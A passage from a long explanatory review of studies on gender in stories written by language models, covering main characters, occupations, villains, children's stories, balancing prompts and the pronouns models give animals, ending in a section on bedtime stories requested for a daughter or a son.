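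Lucy and Bamman selected 2,154 main characters from books and, for each one, ten sentences that named the character without using "he" or "she". GPT-3 wrote five continuations of each sentence, more than 100,000 stories in all. Lucy and Bamman compared these with the passages that follow the same sentences in the books. In one sentence, from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, a character called Douloti understood some things and not others. GPT-3 made Douloti a man in one continuation and a woman in another.

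Software inferred each character's gender, mainly from pronouns. It labeled a character female if at least 75 percent of the character's pronouns were feminine, and male if at least 75 percent were masculine. Almost half of the characters had no pronouns. For those, it used titles such as "Mrs.", and then first names if at least 90 percent of Americans born since 1990 with that name were of one sex.

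Male characters outnumbered female ones in both GPT-3's stories and the books. The gap was slightly smaller when the main character was a woman. The paper plots these counts as bars without giving the numbers, so readers can see that both imbalances favored male characters but not which was larger. The names also limited which genders GPT-3 could assign, since a sentence about someone called Michael more or less settles his gender. GPT-3 could determine gender only for characters with names like Douloti and for those it added.

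Lucy and Bamman used a topic model to compare what the stories were about. This program finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each text belongs to each topic. It found 50 topics, so an average topic takes up 2 percent of a story. They subtracted each topic's share in stories with a male main character from its share in stories with a female one.

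Part of any difference could come from the opening sentences, because novelists may put men and women in different situations. Lucy and Bamman therefore repeated the analysis on 7,334 paired stories, in which GPT-3 continued the same sentence once with a man and once with a woman.

| Topic | Difference in all stories | Difference in paired stories |
|---|---|---|
| Family | +1.4 points | +0.7 points |
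| Appearance | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Politics | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines | −0.8 | −0.4 |

(A plus sign means the topic was more common with a female main character.)

The gender differences for family and machines were half as large in the pairs, so the novelists' sentences explain part of the pattern. The rest arose after GPT-3 itself had generated "he" or "she".

The researchers also collected the verbs and adjectives attached to each character and measured how close in meaning they were to lists of words about appearance, intellect and power. In both the books and GPT-3's stories, the words attached to women were closer to appearance and less close to power than those attached to men, and both differences remained in the pairs. Women scored slightly higher than men on intellect, but that difference disappeared in the pairs.

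The topic differences in GPT-3's stories correlated at 0.84 with those in the books, so GPT-3 linked much the same topics to each sex as the novelists did. However, the correlation would be just as high if GPT-3 had doubled every difference, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 reproduced the differences or amplified them. Lucy and Bamman's scores for appearance and power are more informative, and they found similar gaps between men and women in the stories and the books, which suggests that GPT-3 reproduced them.

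They also tried to change the descriptions through the prompt. Prompts in which the character does something intellectual, such as interpreting or critiquing, led to more intellectual descriptions. Prompts with powerful verbs had no similar effect on power. Even with these prompts, characters who weren't male had less power on average than male characters in general.

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories by a later model, GPT-3.5, with stories that people on Reddit had written from the same prompts. Both the people and the model portrayed female protagonists more positively than male ones, but as less active and less dominant. They also paid more attention to female protagonists' looks and less to their intellect.

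### Women at work in newer models' stories

OpenAI had not yet given GPT-3 the post-training that turned later models into chatbots. Studies of those later models have often found more women than men in their stories. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared stories by people with 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all based on the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his statue. The models' stories, especially GPT-4's, had more female characters than the people's. Even so, 35 percent of the models' stories kept the traditional plot, in which a man creates a woman.

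Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 for stories about "a day in the life" of people in 66 occupations. According to ratings from an earlier study, people associate half of these occupations with women and half with men. The model wrote about 30 stories per occupation. In a sample of 27 stories per occupation, 1,171 main characters were female, 609 were male and two were neither, a male-to-female ratio of 0.52.

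The extra women were mostly in prestigious jobs. Women made up 97 percent of the doctors and at least 80 percent of the astronauts, lawyers, dentists and research scientists, all jobs that people associate with men. Pilots, professors and executives were split about evenly between men and women. But carpenters, butchers and computer programmers were male even more often than the human ratings would suggest.

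Only five of the jobs that people associate with women had any male main characters. If GPT-3.5 had made 10 percent of its nurses male, the probability of finding no male nurse in 30 stories would be about 4 percent. Chance could explain the absence of men in one or two jobs, but not in most of them.

Women therefore outnumbered men two to one overall because they took over some jobs associated with men, while men did not take over jobs associated with women, where the stereotype was exaggerated. Diekman and Murnen found the same asymmetry in children's books recommended as nonsexist.

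Models released after GPT-3.5 also write more female than male characters. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 106 occupations. They asked each model 75 times per occupation for the opening of a story, including the main character's full name. Women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of each model's characters. Across the models, at least 80 percent of characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80 percent were men in only five.

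Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-2 XL, which had no such post-training, and 82 percent of its main characters were male. They suggest that post-training caused the change, perhaps because developers tried to correct an old imbalance and went too far. Spillner suspects the same, and thinks the people who rated the model's answers may have watched for sexism about doctors and lawyers but not about butchers, which would explain why only some jobs changed. But GPT-2 XL is also much smaller and older than the other models and learned from different text. Spillner also mentions that the model may have copied a trend in short stories published online.

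Chen and colleagues also ranked the jobs from most female to most male in each model's stories. All ten rankings matched people's stereotypes slightly better than they matched American employment figures. For two jobs picked at random, GPT-4o mini's ranking matches the human raters' on which is more male roughly 84 percent of the time, and matches the employment figures about 80 percent of the time. Adding women to every job changes the totals but can leave the ranking unchanged.

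### How models describe the additional women

A description of a female doctor can still follow a stereotype. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) examined this using short biographies and character profiles rather than stories. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 wrote them for 63 occupations. On average, women outnumbered men in these texts, even for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States.

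Some prompts named only the job, and the researchers sorted the results by the pronouns the model had used. Other prompts also specified a woman or a man. For each job, the researchers identified the words, other than pronouns, that were significantly more common for one sex. For instance, when the prompt didn't specify an engineer's gender, "empowered" and "young" were typical of GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of women, and "startup" and "technical" were typical of its descriptions of men.

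They then tested whether these words resembled the ones the model used when the prompt specified the sex. For a list of words W, the score is

score = D(W, women) − D(W, men)

where D is the average distance in meaning from each word in W to the nearest word on the list for requested women or requested men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "empowered" and "young" are 0.3 and 0.5 away from the nearest words for requested women, and both 0.6 away from the nearest words for requested men. The score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the minus sign means that the words are closer to those for requested women.

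For every job and model with enough data, the words describing women had a negative score and those describing men had a positive one. So when a model makes an engineer female without being asked, it describes her much as it would if the user had requested a female engineer. The pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o-mini wrote about more women.

When Mickel and colleagues grouped the words by meaning, words about empathy, yoga, passion, diversity and advocacy were more typical of women, and words about sports of men. The researchers count "inspiring" and "prestigious" among the harmful words for women, arguing that praise for individual achievement can distract from the obstacles women face. That is debatable, since many readers would see an award-winning engineer as a good role model. The evidence that the descriptions differ is much stronger than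 the evidence that all of the differences do harm. The analysis leaves out jobs in which one sex made up less than 10 percent of the characters, and those may be the most stereotyped.

### Heroines with male villains

Most of these studies consider only one character per story, but *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2025) considers whole casts. Its prompt was based on the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who sorted the characters of folktales by their role in the plot. The prompt asked for a story of about 500 words with a main character, a villain, a helper, a "desired character" and a dispatcher, who sends the main character on the quest. It avoided Propp's terms "hero" and "princess", which suggest a sex. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote five stories, and the researchers read all 15 closely.

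| Role | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Main character | 27% | 73% |
| Villain | 100% | 0% |
| Helper | 67% | 33% |
| Desired character | 47% | 47% |
| Dispatcher | 62% | 38% |
| All characters | 61% | 38% |

(One of the desired "characters" was an object.)

Gemini and Claude always wrote a female main character, while ChatGPT did so once. The main characters were 11 women and 4 men, or about 0.4 men per woman. Among all characters, there were 1.6 men per woman. Villains account for nearly all of the male surplus, since the percentages imply about 29 men and 28 women in the other roles.

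Fifteen stories are too few to rank the models, but chance is unlikely to explain the result for villains. If each villain were equally likely to be a man or a woman, all 15 would be men about once in 33,000 tries.

The plots were more traditional than the choice of main character. In one of Gemini's stories, the heroine flees from the villain and the man she desires saves her. In another, the heroine is a ship's captain who tries to save a man, but she fails and the villain kills everyone. Claude's heroines guard libraries, lighthouses or incriminating documents, often with the help of female experts, but a man usually steps in when the conflict becomes physical. In two of ChatGPT's four stories with a male hero, he has to rescue a woman. The stories often described women as graceful, pale or slim as well as resilient, and men as strong, scarred or odd-looking.

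A count of main characters would not show any of this. But Raffini and colleagues did not have people write stories from the same prompt, so the study can't show whether people would have written anything different. The prompt asked for a villain and a desired character, which invites a fairy-tale plot from any writer.

### Stories for young children

None of the results so far come from stories written for children. Spillner tried asking for "children's stories" and noticed a similar bias, but did not analyze it further.

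*Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models* (Bhandari and Brennan, 2023) compared 6,100 children's stories by three early models with 132 published ones. It measured reading difficulty, offensive language, topics and sentence structure, but not gender. Models that continued an old tale imitated its long sentences and harsher language, while a model that received only an instruction wrote sentences about as long as those in modern stories. If the same is true of gender, a model could write more old-fashioned male and female characters when given the first lines of a fairy tale than when simply asked for a story.

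Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) measured gender in children's stories in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*. They asked five models for a story of one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. The prompt didn't specify who the characters were or who would hear the story, whereas *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) tests requests that mention a daughter or a son. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek's R1 in different sizes.

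The researchers counted the gendered words in each story, using a list of 14,255 names, pronouns and nouns, and calculated the male share. They averaged this share over each model's stories. In some further prompts, they asked for a story "about humans" with a particular trait, such as "caring" or "reckless", or with a particular kind of ending.

| Model | Male share, plain request | Male share, humans and one trait or ending |
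|---|---|---|
| R1, smallest | 47% | 59% |
| R1, medium | 71% | 62% |
| R1, largest | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% |

Given the plain request, four of the five models used more than twice as many male words as female words. The exception was the smallest R1, whose stories human readers judged the worst.

Masoudian and colleagues conclude that adding a trait reduces the bias. However, only their requests with a trait or ending asked for humans. The plain request also allowed animals, and Finkley and colleagues found that few animals in models' stories are female. Some of the drop from 72 to 64 percent may therefore come from removing animals. Asking for humans without a trait would show whether it does.

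The male share stayed above half in every model when the characters had to be human, so animal characters can't explain the whole imbalance. This is surprising given Chen's results, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote mostly about women when the prompt named an occupation. The same two models used mostly male words in stories for a three-year-old.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Chen and colleagues counted main characters, while Masoudian and colleagues counted words for everyone in the story, so a story about a girl with a father and two brothers could count as mostly male. But a short story usually mentions its main character most often, so the measures probably don't explain all of the disagreement. The difference in prompts may also matter. If post-training trained the models to avoid sexism about jobs, as Spillner suspects, it may not have had the same effect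 on a story about a child with a ball. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for both kinds of story and counting only the main characters. They would also need to include newer models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

The requested trait also affected the characters' gender. Psychologists class both recklessness and assertiveness as masculine stereotypes, but 95 percent of GPT-4o's stories about recklessness were more male than its average story, compared with 31 percent of its stories about assertiveness. In most of the models, unpleasant masculine traits made the stories more male, while pleasant ones tended to make them slightly more female. The results for adult fiction were similar, in that women became doctors and astronauts but the villains were still men.

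### Elara and Lily

In Raffini's study, the main character in all five of Gemini's stories was called Elara. Masoudian and colleagues print five sample stories, one from each model, and three of them include a girl named Lily. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) reports that certain names recurred in the 1,290 reading stories that each model wrote per experiment. These findings come from small samples or passing remarks, so they don't show how often models name a child Lily when the prompt doesn't state the child's gender.

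One especially likely name can affect the balance of boys and girls even if a model otherwise favors neither. Suppose a model naming a story's main character gives "Lily" a probability of 10 percent, and 45 other girls' names and 45 boys' names 1 percent each. The main character is then a girl 55 percent of the time. If a lower temperature squares the probabilities, as in the earlier example with "he" and "it", Lily's share rises to 53 percent, and girls' names together reach 76 percent. Post-training could have a similar effect if it made the most likely names even more likely.

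The same thing would happen in the other direction if the favorite name were Max. This could help explain why models as similar as ChatGPT, with four heroes in five stories, and Gemini, with five heroines, differ so much in the gender of their main characters. None of these studies tests the idea, but forbidding the most common name and counting again would be an easy test.

### Asking a model for balance

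The simplest remedy is to ask for equal numbers. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) tested this and a more elaborate method in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*. They asked three models for very short stories about adults at work, not stories for children. The requests covered 25 groups of occupations and were for 24 stories at a time, in which each character had a stated gender and ethnicity.

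The elaborate method has three steps:

1. The model writes 24 stories, and the researchers count the characters by gender and ethnicity.
2. They show the model the counts and ask it to explain them. Claude, for example, attributed its characters in food service partly to an old association between cooking and women.
3. They ask for 24 new stories with equal proportions and include the explanation in the prompt.

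A separate prompt asked only for an "equal and balanced proportion", without an explanation. The table shows the percentage of occupational groups in which a model wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Balance plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

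The explanation helped only Claude. Llama did better with the simple request, and GPT-4 Turbo's share of balanced groups fell from 40 to 32 percent because women outnumbered men in more groups. That is a difference of only two groups out of 25, so it could be chance.

Before any intervention, 51.5 percent of each model's characters were female, so the totals needed little correction. The method did more to balance combinations of gender and ethnicity. With the simple request for balance, Claude's most common combination appeared 1.8 times as often as in an equal split, and its rarest 0.5 times as often. With the explanation, these figures were 1.3 and 0.7.

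It is also unclear why the explanation works when it does. A model writes its explanation after the stories, so it may not describe what produced them. Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as text that points to recurring patterns, not as evidence of the model's reasoning.

The bigger obstacle for a parent is that the models wrote 24 stories in one answer. A model can balance a list based on the characters it has already written, but a request for a single bedtime story gives it no list to balance. The models seem to have balanced their lists even with the plain request, since tossing a coin for each character would give exactly 12 women and 12 men in only 16 percent of groups. A storytelling app could get equal numbers by choosing the main character's sex at random and adding it to the prompt. The differences in description that Mickel and colleagues found would probably remain,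 though, because they also appeared when the prompt specified a woman or a man.

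## Animal stories by six language models compared with human answers

Newer language models usually write more women than men when a prompt names an occupation, but they rarely make animals female. In the 23,800 animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, 40.6 percent of the main animals were male, 2.2 percent were female and 57.2 percent were neutral.

### One unfinished line

Finkley and colleagues told each model to "Complete the line below" in up to three sentences, giving it a line such as "… and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, …". They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit) and the place (river, farm, kitchen or store). They chose the places partly to test stereotypes, since a kitchen might suggest a female character and a farm a male one.

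Five of the models ran at three temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran at two, because its default temperature is also its maximum. With 50 repeats of every combination, each of the five wrote 4,200 stories (7 × 4 × 3 × 50) and Claude wrote 2,800, so Claude counts slightly less in the averages.

The researchers determined each animal's gender from its pronouns, using coreference software to link each pronoun to its character. In the stories they checked by hand, the software made no mistakes with males, but about a fifth of the animals it labeled feminine were neutral. They then reviewed the stories labeled neutral, but they don't mention reviewing the feminine ones. If a fifth of the 513 stories counted as female are mistakes, the true number would be about 410, or 1.7 percent of all stories.

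### Six models, six different mixes

The last two columns of this table follow from the published percentages and counts.

| | Neutral | Male | Female | Males per female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 130 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 | 7% |
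| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 19 | 5% |
| People (river only) | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 3.0 | 25% |

Mistral wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, and all nine were cats. Claude had the largest percentage of females and was the only model to write at least one female of every species.

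Olmo 3 wrote 3.6 male animals for every female, close to the people's ratio of 3.0, and the difference is small enough to be chance. The other five models all wrote at least nine males for every female. Olmo 3 also wrote few females, but its ratio is lower because it wrote very few males. If a fifth of its 135 female animals are software mistakes, its ratio rises to about 4.5.

The animals' gender varied widely by species. Dogs were male in 67 percent of their stories, bears in 62 percent and rabbits in 54 percent. In the 3,400 stories about each species, 19 dogs, 8 bears and 43 rabbits were female. The models produced about 265 male bears for every female bear, compared with about four in the human answers.

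Cats made up 53 percent of the female animals in the models' stories, or about 270 stories, and 82 percent of cat stories were neutral. These figures imply that roughly 40 percent of the cats with a gender were female, compared with 34 percent in the people's stories. The models therefore did not widen the gap between male and female cats, and their very high overall ratio of males to females comes from the other animals.

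Finkley and colleagues describe the effect of the setting as minor. The percentage of females ranged only from 1.6 in the store to 2.8 at the river, and it was lower in the kitchen (1.8) than on the farm (2.4). But when females are this rare, a difference of one percentage point greatly changes the ratio of males to females. There were 11 males per female at the river, 19 on the farm, 22 in the kitchen and 29 in the store. This matters for the comparison with people, whose animals all went to the river.

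### From 3 to 1 to 11 to 1

The fair comparison with the human answers uses the models' 5,950 river stories. The animal was neutral in 65.6 percent of these stories, male in 31.6 percent and female in 2.8 percent, or about 11 males for every female. In people's answers, 39.8 percent of the animals were male and 13.4 percent female, or about 3 males for every female. The models' ratio was therefore nearly four times as high, although they wrote male animals less often than people did.

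The models wrote fewer males than people did, but males made up a larger share of their gendered animals. This is possible because the models wrote more neutral animals. Per 100 stories, they wrote about 19 more neutral animals than people did, 8 fewer males and 11 fewer females. If the additional neutral animals had replaced males and females in the proportions found in the human answers, the models would have written about 26 males and 9 females, but they wrote 32 and 3. Of the 10.6-percentage-point drop in females, about 4.7 points come from the increase in neutral animals and 5.9 from a stronger lean toward males among the rest.

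The paper reports that models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. This comes from dividing the people's 13.4 percent by 2.2 percent, the models' average over all four settings. Dividing by the models' 2.8 percent for the river stories gives 4.8, so "about five times" is the better estimate. The same correction widens the gap for neutral animals, which models wrote 1.4 times as often as people in the river stories, rather than the 1.2 times the paper reports.

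| | Males per female | Females among all animals |
|---|---|---|
| Popular picture books | 2.1 | 1 in 3 |
| People's river stories | 3.0 | 1 in 7 |
| Models' river stories | 11 | 1 in 36 |
| Models' stories, all settings | 19 | 1 in 46 |

The first row covers the picture books The Pudding counted, including their supporting characters. The models' ratio is also far above Casey's 3.09 for non-human main characters in fiction. So on average, the models amplify the imbalance compared with any of these human baselines. Olmo is the exception, with a ratio near the people's.

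### Whether neutral wording pushed the females out

Finkley and colleagues called their paper *Neutrality Bites* because they think putting neutrality first can erase female characters. The models' stories partly support this, since neutral wording was most common for birds and cats, which people are relatively likely to make female.

| Animal | Neutral in models' river stories | Neutral in people's stories |
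|---|---|---|
| Bird | 99% | 64% |
| Cat | 89% | 53% |
| Mouse | 67% | 40% |
| Pig | 63% | 46% |
| Bear | 55% | 43% |
| Rabbit | 53% | 39% |
| Dog | 36% | 43% |

Removing birds and cats from the gendered animals leaves mostly dogs, bears and rabbits, which lean male, but this lowers the female share only slightly. If the models had kept their own share of neutral stories for each species but chosen between "he" and "she" as people do for that species, about 24 percent of their gendered animals would have been female, compared with 25 percent of people's. The models' actual share was 8 percent.

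Dogs are the clearest case. People made 13 percent of their dogs female and 44 percent male. In the models' river stories, at most 2 percent of the dogs were female and at least 62 percent were male. Neutral wording can't explain why there were so few female dogs, because the models made dogs neutral less often than people did.

Comparing the models also suggests that neutral wording mostly hides their lean toward males, by making the male percentage look moderate. If neutral wording replaced females, the most neutral models should have the most lopsided ratios. Mistral fits that prediction, but Olmo, the most neutral of the six, has the most even ratio, and the two least neutral models have about 36 males per female. Six models are too few to establish a rule.

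### Where the neutral wording comes from

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral wording as a safeguard against gender bias. Walsh calls this a hypothesis, according to the University of Washington. The main evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote neutral animals in 57 percent of its stories and its newer model, GPT-5.1, in 33 percent. Post-training could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the models. The drop also fits the hypothesis poorly, since a company adding safeguards would presumably make its newer model more neutral.

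There is also some tension within the paper, because the researchers chose animals partly in the expectation that developers had not built safeguards for such stories, as they almost certainly have for stories about doctors. Both ideas could be right if training meant for human characters also affects animals. But the models used "they", the usual neutral pronoun for a person, for a single animal only twice. They wrote "it" instead, which is ordinary English for an animal. It's also not obvious why a general safeguard would make nearly all birds neutral but only a third of dogs. Habits of English usage might explain the difference, and people also wrote neutral birds more often than any other neutral animal.

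The evidence for a safeguard is stronger with human characters. For *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) asked for a short sketch of Riley, a bullied high school student, without specifying Riley's gender. In spring 2023, he sent the request 50 times each to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI. Of 197 sketches, 90 used "they", 43 "he" and 12 "she", while the other 52 used hardly any pronouns. Nearly all the sketches that avoided pronouns came from one mode of Bing, which twice produced the word "Rileyself". Few writers would use that word, so the model is unlikely to have learned it from ordinary text. Gillespie concludes that the companies almost certainly intervened. Finkley and colleagues don't report anything as odd in the animal stories.

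*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the effect of post-training directly by comparing stories that one model wrote before and after it. The stories were about workers in 15 occupations, and the model was Olmo 3, in the same size as Finkley's version. Compared with the model after its initial learning from text, the odds that a character was female were 2.3 times as high after training on example answers, 2.8 times as high after further training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.1 times as high after final training on tasks with checkable solutions. If half the characters had been female at first, the last figure would mean that 76 percent were female at the end.

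Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the earliest version received the opening of a story to continue, while the later ones received an instruction. The three later versions had the same prompt, and the differences between them are too small to be certain. The training text does not easily explain the increase. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones in the example answers, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male.

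*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found a change in the same direction in an older Olmo model. Before post-training, the model underrepresented women in 220 occupations slightly more than its training text did. Post-training reduced the underrepresentation but left the stereotypes about who does which job.

So in the Olmo models, post-training seems to add women to stories about people. Neither study can show whether it also adds neutral characters. Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in missing details such as gender, and they left out of this comparison any stories that still didn't specify a gender. Thaler and colleagues also discarded texts without gendered words.

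The missing experiment, giving the river line to all four versions of Olmo 3 and counting the pronouns, would be easy to run. The line is an unfinished sentence, so even the earliest version could continue it without an instruction. If that version also wrote about 85 percent neutral animals, the neutral wording would come from the text. If it wrote about half, as people do, post-training would be the likely cause. The result would also show whether "he" or "she" declines first. However, it would settle the question only for Olmo, whose ratio least needs explaining. OpenAI would have to run the test on GPT-5.1.

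### How much depends on the prompt

Each of the 23,800 stories continues a version of the same sentence. The stories also vary less than one might expect from so many. Finkley told the University of Washington that the same tropes kept coming up, such as a wise old owl gathering the animals around a fire.

Gao and Kreiss (2025) showed in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* how much the wording of a test can affect its results. They gave six models short texts such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Some versions added an instruction to complete the description, and some also mentioned inferring the person's gender. To compare two versions, they added up the sizes of the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the total. For example, if "he" drops from 60 to 30 percent, "she" stays at 20 and "they"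 rises from 20 to 50, the score is (30 + 0 + 30)/2 = 30 points, or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For most models the average score was about 0.5, a very large change for a few added words. Wording that made the text look more like a test of gender bias led to more "they" and less "he", while the effect on "she" varied by model. Gao and Kreiss also put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of the questions in an existing test. One model's bias score fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and another's fell from 0.42 to −0.10, which reversed the direction of its bias.

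Finkley's prompt never mentions gender, and in most of the models that Gao and Kreiss tested, mentioning gender had a larger effect than adding an instruction. But the prompt does contain an instruction, and it looks more like a test question than something a parent would type, so a more natural request might produce fewer neutral animals. This is a guess, because Gao and Kreiss studied people, not animals, and models that shift from "he" to "they" for people may not shift from "he" to "it" for animals.

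The prompt doesn't mention children either, and three sentences are much shorter than a bedtime story. Length probably matters a lot, because "he" and "she" are harder to avoid in a longer story. If models switch from "it" to "he" partway through, as some translators of children's books did, longer stories will have fewer neutral animals and perhaps many more males.

A check by the news site GeekWire is consistent with this. It asked Gemini Storybook for three children's stories, about a bear, a bird and a cat, and got three male characters. In Finkley's data, 96 percent of birds and 82 percent of cats were neutral. Three stories are weak evidence, since all three characters would be male one time in eight if males and females were equally likely. But they are full-length stories from a product that parents use.

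The Pudding's volunteers don't represent the general public, which weakens the comparison. But a representative sample would need a ratio of 11 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 to match the models, and neither the counts of books nor the studies of parents suggest that people lean that far. People also answered a slightly different prompt, which included the question of what the bear did. Only a survey with all four settings could show whether people's ratio rises in the kitchen and the store as the models' did.

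The result applies only to English. In a language where every noun has a grammatical gender, a model may have no equivalent of "it" to use for a bear.

The six models are also no longer their developers' newest, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on later ones. Seattle's Child's *Why are all the bears boys?* suggests that the bias may be getting worse over time, but this rests mainly on a comparison of two OpenAI models, which is too few to show a trend. GPT-5.1 wrote more males than the older GPT-4o, and a smaller share of its gendered animals were female (3 percent against 7).

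### What a model should do with a bear of unknown sex

Which model does best depends on whether researchers judge the models by how often they leave an animal's gender open, how evenly they split the rest between male and female, or how closely they match human writers. Olmo leaves the gender open far more often than the other models, and it also comes closest to an even split. GPT-4o comes closest to people's mix of male, female and neutral animals, at a distance of 0.11 on Gao and Kreiss's scale, and Olmo is the furthest away, at 0.39.

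There is a good case for neutral wording, since the prompt doesn't say what sex the bear is and a model that writes "it" adds nothing the user didn't ask for. *ProText* (2026), a collection of texts for measuring how often models misgender people, treats neutral wording as the intended behavior when a text leaves someone's gender open. The comparison is limited because a model can get a real person's gender wrong, whereas an invented bear has no gender until the story gives it one.

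A better argument is based on the surplus of males instead of the ratio. Per 100 river stories, the models wrote 29 more males than females, close to the 26 more that people wrote. Olmo, across all settings, wrote only 8 more. If children learn whom an activity is for from the hero's gender, as Seitz's experiment with invented words suggests, a child would get fewer lessons that adventures are for boys from a hundred of Olmo's stories than from a hundred stories by people. But this holds only if listeners don't assign a gender to a bear that has none in the story, and mothers in DeLoache's study often called such bears "he".

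Walsh told Seattle's Child that neutral wording seems good "on the surface", but that female characters disappeared and the skew toward males remained. Finkley and colleagues welcome gender-neutral language for people, but they don't think calling a talking pig "it" includes anyone, and they suggest the pronoun may make the pig seem more like an object.

They draw on Gillespie's argument that visibility matters both to the people a story represents and to everyone else, who learn from stories that those people belong in public life. Gillespie says that letting users ask for a particular kind of character, as developers might suggest, solves only half the problem, because people who don't ask never meet the character. Many users also keep whatever a tool gives them by default. By the same reasoning, a parent can ask for a female bear, but children whose parents don't ask still hear about male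 bears.

A user is also unlikely to notice the pattern, because they see only the story they asked for, whereas critics can examine a publisher's whole list. Even Walsh, who read hundreds of picture books to count their animals, said that the books felt less male-dominated one at a time than they were in total.

Equal numbers of male and female characters would fix the visibility problem. Finkley and colleagues recommend that developers spread characters more evenly over male, female, non-binary and ambiguous. Gillespie doubts that any such number can be neutral. He asked for about 200 love stories and got one with a same-sex couple, but he points out that nobody agrees on the right number or on which country's population should set it. He is also uneasy about a few companies making that decision. For male and female animals, an even split is at least an obvious choice, but it leaves open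 whether half of the bears should be female or whether female cats can offset male bears.

Counting male and female characters also doesn't measure how they are portrayed. When Gillespie asked for 200 stories about someone who faces discrimination at work and then goes home to cook, the main character was female in 195. The stories portrayed these women as victims who find comfort in the kitchen.

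Matching human writers is the weakest of the three goals. It would preserve a ratio of 3 to 1, or 2 to 1 if the model followed picture books, and there seems to be little reason for a new tool to aim for that. Human answers are more useful for measuring what a model adds to an existing imbalance. Gadhia and colleagues use employment statistics this way, as a reference point rather than a target.

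A model could combine neutral wording with equal numbers of males and females by leaving 57 percent of its animals neutral, as these six did on average, and dividing the other 43 percent evenly. Gillespie mentions that a model could also ask the user about the characters before it writes, but he worries that the list of possible questions is endless and that users would find them tiresome. One question might be enough for a talking bear, though parents who answer "a boy" out of habit would bring back the imbalance found in human answers.

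## Bedtime stories requested for a daughter or a son

A parent who asks a language model for a story for a daughter will probably get one about a girl, so researchers learn little by counting heroines in such stories. They can instead send a model the same request twice, once for a daughter and once for a son, and compare other features of the stories, such as the hero's character or the setting. The requests don't mention what the child likes, so any consistent difference comes from what the model associates with girls and boys.

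### Flowers, princesses and dragons

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral for short bedtime stories. The person asking was a mother, father or "parent", and the story was for a daughter, son or "child". Nearly all the requests also named the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Each model answered each of the 369 different requests five times. Excluding four stories that were not in English left 5,531.

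Two people read 1,000 of the stories and listed the main character's attributes, such as "curly blond hair" or "kind", and GPT-4o labeled the rest. The lists contained 2,536 different attributes, which the researchers sorted into physical, emotional, mental, moral and other. They checked the labels with a program that scores how similar two lists are in meaning. The two people's lists scored 84.5 out of 100 on average when compared with each other, and 75.5 when compared with GPT-4o's. These scores are hard to judge because heroes of children's stories share many traits, so lists from two different stories might also score fairly high.

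Attributes related to appearance were 55.26 percent more common for girls than for boys. These made up 12.7 percent of all attributes, so if the 55.26 percent figure compares shares, they were roughly 10 percent of the boys' attributes and 15 percent of the girls'. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for the figure. It is also unclear about whether the figure compares stories about girls and boys, as the abstract suggests, or stories for girls and boys, as the conclusion suggests.

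The researchers also looked for the words most closely tied to each kind of request.

| Request for | Words in the story | Attributes of the main character |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter | flower, garden, love, sky | hair, gentle, imaginative, loving |
| A son | wisdom, dragon, returned, deep | young, adventurous, hero, brave |

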